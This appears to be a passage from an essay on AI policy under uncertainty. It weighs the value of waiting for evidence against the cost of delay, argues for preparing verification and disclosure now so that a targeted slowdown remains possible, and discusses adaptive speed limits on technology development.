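The invented rule shows how to weigh the benefit of finding out which group is right against the loss from waiting. When the two groups were equally likely to be right, finding out before acting raised the expected benefit from 0.6 points to 2.2. If each month of waiting reduces that benefit by 0.22 points, waiting is better only if the answer arrives within about seven months. If the answer will take two years, the decision-maker should act on the average now or, better, adopt a version that both groups accept.

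Some evidence will arrive only if people prepare for it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, but they warn that their preferred way of pacing will be impossible without preparation now. A government that waits without funding verification or requiring disclosure therefore gives up the option of a targeted slowdown. If the danger then becomes obvious, the government may have to choose between a blanket ban and no action.

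A government can also set a speed limit between full speed and a full stop while it learns. Gan cites a result by Koh and Sanguanmoo that a limit which adapts as people learn about a technology's dangers gives the best worst-case guarantee. A loose limit that tightens if a threshold is crossed suits someone who expects clear warnings. Someone who expects the first clear warning to be a catastrophe would be better served by starting with a tight limit and loosening it as safety evidence comes in.
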